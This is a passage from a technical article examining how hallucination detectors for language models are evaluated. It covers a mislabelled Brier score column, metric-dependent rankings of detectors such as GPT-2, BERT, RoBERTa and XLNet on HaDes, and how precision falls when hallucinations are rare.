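Li and colleagues compare the detectors in OpenHalDet, a newer benchmark, mainly by AUC, which is not enough to recover a confusion matrix. *HalluSAE* (2026), a paper on a detector that uses a model's internal features, reports accuracy, recall and specificity as well as AUC. Its test sets contain equal numbers of hallucinated and factual items, so accuracy should equal the simple average of recall and specificity, and a reader can quickly check each row.

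### A Brier score under another name

Liu, Zhang and colleagues label one column "BSS", for Brier Skill Score, and mark it with a downward arrow to show that lower is better. The label and the arrow contradict each other, because a higher skill score is better.

Three clues show that the column contains ordinary Brier scores and that the arrow is right. The paper describes the metric as a mean squared error. The example output in the code's documentation, 0.1896, is about the Brier score one would expect from a moderately good detector on balanced data. The three detectors with the highest AUCs also have the three lowest values in the column, whereas one would expect them to have the highest values if these were skill scores.

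To get the true skill score, a reader needs the recovered prevalence. Always forecasting 47.2% would give a Brier score of 0.472 × 0.528 = 0.249. Offline BERT's score of 0.1906 therefore corresponds to a skill of

1 − 0.1906 / 0.249 = 0.24.

The seven detectors that output probabilities have skill scores between 0.21 and 0.25. A reader who mistook the printed numbers for skill scores would find their size plausible but would rank the detectors in the wrong order. Online RoBERTa, for example, has the highest printed number, 19.77, but the lowest skill score.

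The misnaming also appears in a review by Luo and colleagues, which defines the Brier skill score as the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities. A reader who learned the term there would misread papers that use it correctly.

Even a correctly calculated skill score can make a detector look better than it is if the test set mixes groups with different hallucination rates, as the medical questions did. Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, describe the same problem in weather forecasting. In one of their examples, pooling two islands with different climates makes forecasts appear skilful even though they contain only each island's usual weather. They recommend analysing such groups separately.

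HaDes contains groups like these. About a tenth of the marked phrases are named entities, such as people's names or dates, and over 90% of those are hallucinated. A forecast based only on whether the phrase is a named entity would have a skill of about 0.06 on the whole dataset, about a quarter of offline BERT's skill, without using the passage. Word type adds more information, since about two thirds of the marked verbs are not hallucinated.

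### Which detector did best

Liu, Zhang and colleagues conclude that GPT-2 is the best online detector on most metrics. It leads in seven of the ten columns of their online table, including accuracy and the G-mean. But BERT has a higher AUC (78.83% against 77.71%) and a lower Brier score (0.1866 against 0.1913).

All seven columns come from one confusion matrix per detector, so they are not seven separate pieces of evidence. GPT-2 found two more hallucinations than BERT (369 against 367) and raised five fewer false alarms (144 against 149). This lead of seven items out of 1,200 puts GPT-2 ahead in all seven columns, but it could easily disappear on another test set.

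BERT's advantages depend on the scores themselves. Of the 358,844 (566 × 634) pairs of a hallucinated and a sound item, BERT ranks about 4,000 more correctly than GPT-2 does. This lead is also small enough to be due to chance. If both leads are real, GPT-2 is slightly better at the threshold in use and BERT is better on average over all thresholds. A developer who can move the threshold would then have reason to prefer BERT, or at least to compare the two ROC curves near the false positive rate they can accept.

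The paper reports significance tests in favour of GPT-2, based on the average of five runs. The tests cover accuracy, the G-mean and F1 but not the AUC or the Brier score, so BERT's advantages are untested. They can show that GPT-2's lead doesn't depend on a lucky training run, but not that it would hold on different test items.

The paper's claim that every model performs better offline also depends on the metric. RoBERTa and XLNet have better offline results on accuracy, G-mean, AUC and Brier score. BERT has higher accuracy and G-mean offline, but its AUC and Brier score are slightly better online.

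| BERT | Online | Offline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Items flagged | 516 | 593 |
| Hallucinations found | 367 | 411 |
| False alarms | 149 | 182 |
| Accuracy | 71.0% | 71.9% |
| AUC | 78.8% | 78.6% |
| Brier score | 0.187 | 0.191 |

BERT flags 77 more items offline than online. Of these, 44 are hallucinated and 33 are not, which accounts for its entire lead of 11 correct labels. Lowering the online detector's threshold might have had a similar effect, so the accuracy figures are weak evidence that BERT benefits from seeing the later text. A separate experiment in the paper also casts doubt on that benefit. It varied how much surrounding text BERT could see, and the offline advantage vanished when the context was long.

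Two detectors with nearly equal AUCs can still classify items differently. Offline RoBERTa and XLNet differ by only 0.2 points in AUC and 0.0001 in Brier score, but RoBERTa finds more hallucinations (400 against 360) and raises more false alarms (160 against 126). The paper doesn't state the threshold. If it was 0.5 for both, RoBERTa gave more items a hallucination probability above 0.5.

Recall can also vary between test sets while the AUC hardly changes. In the sample output in the code's documentation, an offline BERT detector has an AUC of 77.9% on the 1,000 validation items, less than a point below the published test result. Its recall on hallucinated items is only 60.2%, compared with 72.6% in the published result. The released model may come from a different training run than the one in the paper, which could also explain part of the difference.

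### The same detector at 2% prevalence

All these results come from a test set where almost half of the marked phrases are hallucinated. The next table applies offline XLNet's error rates to two other prevalences: roughly 90%, as in the early annotation rounds, and 2%, a plausible rate for a model answering easy questions.

| | 90% hallucinated | Test set (47.2%) | 2% hallucinated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
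| Recall, hallucinated | 63.6% | 63.6% | 63.6% |
| G-mean | 71.4% | 71.4% | 71.4% |
| Precision, hallucinated | 96.6% | 74.1% | 6.1% |
| F1, hallucinated | 76.7% | 68.4% | 11.2% |
| Accuracy | 65.3% | 72.3% | 79.8% |
| Accuracy of the best constant label | 90.0% | 52.8% | 98.0% |

At 2% prevalence, 10,000 phrases would include 200 hallucinations. XLNet would flag 127 of them and raise about 1,950 false alarms, so a reviewer would read about 15 false alarms for each hallucination it found. Its false positive rate would have to fall from 19.9% to 1.3%, with recall unchanged, for half of its flags to be correct.

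If the scores follow the bell-curve model from the section on the AUC, raising the threshold until the false positive rate is 1% would leave XLNet with a recall of about 12%. Only about 19% of its flags would be correct.

The ranking of the detectors also changes. RoBERTa is nine points more accurate than the SVM on the test set, but at 2% prevalence the SVM would be slightly ahead, with 75.7% against 74.7%, because accuracy then depends almost entirely on specificity. The higher accuracy doesn't make the SVM a better detector, since it finds half of the hallucinations and RoBERTa finds 71%.

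These projections assume that XLNet's two recalls would stay the same. That is doubtful because the HaDes team selected the items with the help of earlier detectors, and BERT wrote the errors. Hallucinations in a model's own writing could be easier or harder to find. The paper tests such text only once, by running the offline BERT detector on a sample written by GPT-3 and discussing a few of the phrases it highlighted, which is too little to estimate either recall. A developer would need to label some of their own model's output to estimate them. The 6% is best used as a warning about what to expect from a false positive rate near 20%.

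### When two metrics disagree

Once the figures are consistent and correctly named, a disagreement between metrics can help a reader decide what to ask for next. When two detectors have the same AUC but different G-means, it is usually because their thresholds lead them to flag different shares of the examples, as with RoBERTa and XLNet. Their ROC curves may also have different shapes. Comparing their recalls at the same false positive rate removes the effect of the thresholds, and repeating this at several rates shows whether the curves cross.

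When the AUCs are equal but the Brier scores differ, calibration is the likely cause. Baygin and colleagues simulated 5,000 items with known true probabilities, then made the predictions too cautious by halving their log-odds and overconfident by doubling them. The AUC was 0.825 in all three versions, and accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 was 76.9%. The Brier score was 0.157 for the true probabilities, 0.170 for the cautious predictions and 0.168 for the overconfident ones. The log loss, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, was lower for the cautious predictions (0.519) than for the overconfident ones (0.547).

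The calibration slope shows whether predictions are too cautious or overconfident. It is the multiplier on the predicted log-odds that best fits the outcomes, so it is near 1 for accurate probabilities. In the simulation, it was 2.08 for the cautious predictions and 0.52 for the overconfident ones.

The other two disagreements in the table below usually mean that hallucinations are rare. Their examples come from the judge jev on chains of reasoning and the probe for the first token of a hallucinated span, both discussed earlier.

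| Disagreement | Example | Likely cause | What to ask for next |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal AUC, different G-mean | Offline RoBERTa and XLNet: AUCs of 78.7% and 78.9%, G-means of 72.7% and 71.4% | Different thresholds, or ROC curves of different shapes | Recall of both detectors at the same false positive rate |
| Equal AUC, different Brier score | Simulated predictions: AUC of 0.825, Brier scores from 0.157 to 0.170 | One set of probabilities is too cautious or overconfident | The calibration slope, and the Brier score after recalibration |
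| High accuracy, low recall of hallucinations | Jev: accuracy of 87%, recall of 19% | Few hallucinations, and a threshold that few of them reach | The prevalence and the full confusion matrix |
| High AUC, low precision | Onset probe: AUC of 0.900, precision of 32% | Few hallucinations, so a small false positive rate still means many false alarms | The prevalence in use, and recall at a very low false positive rate |
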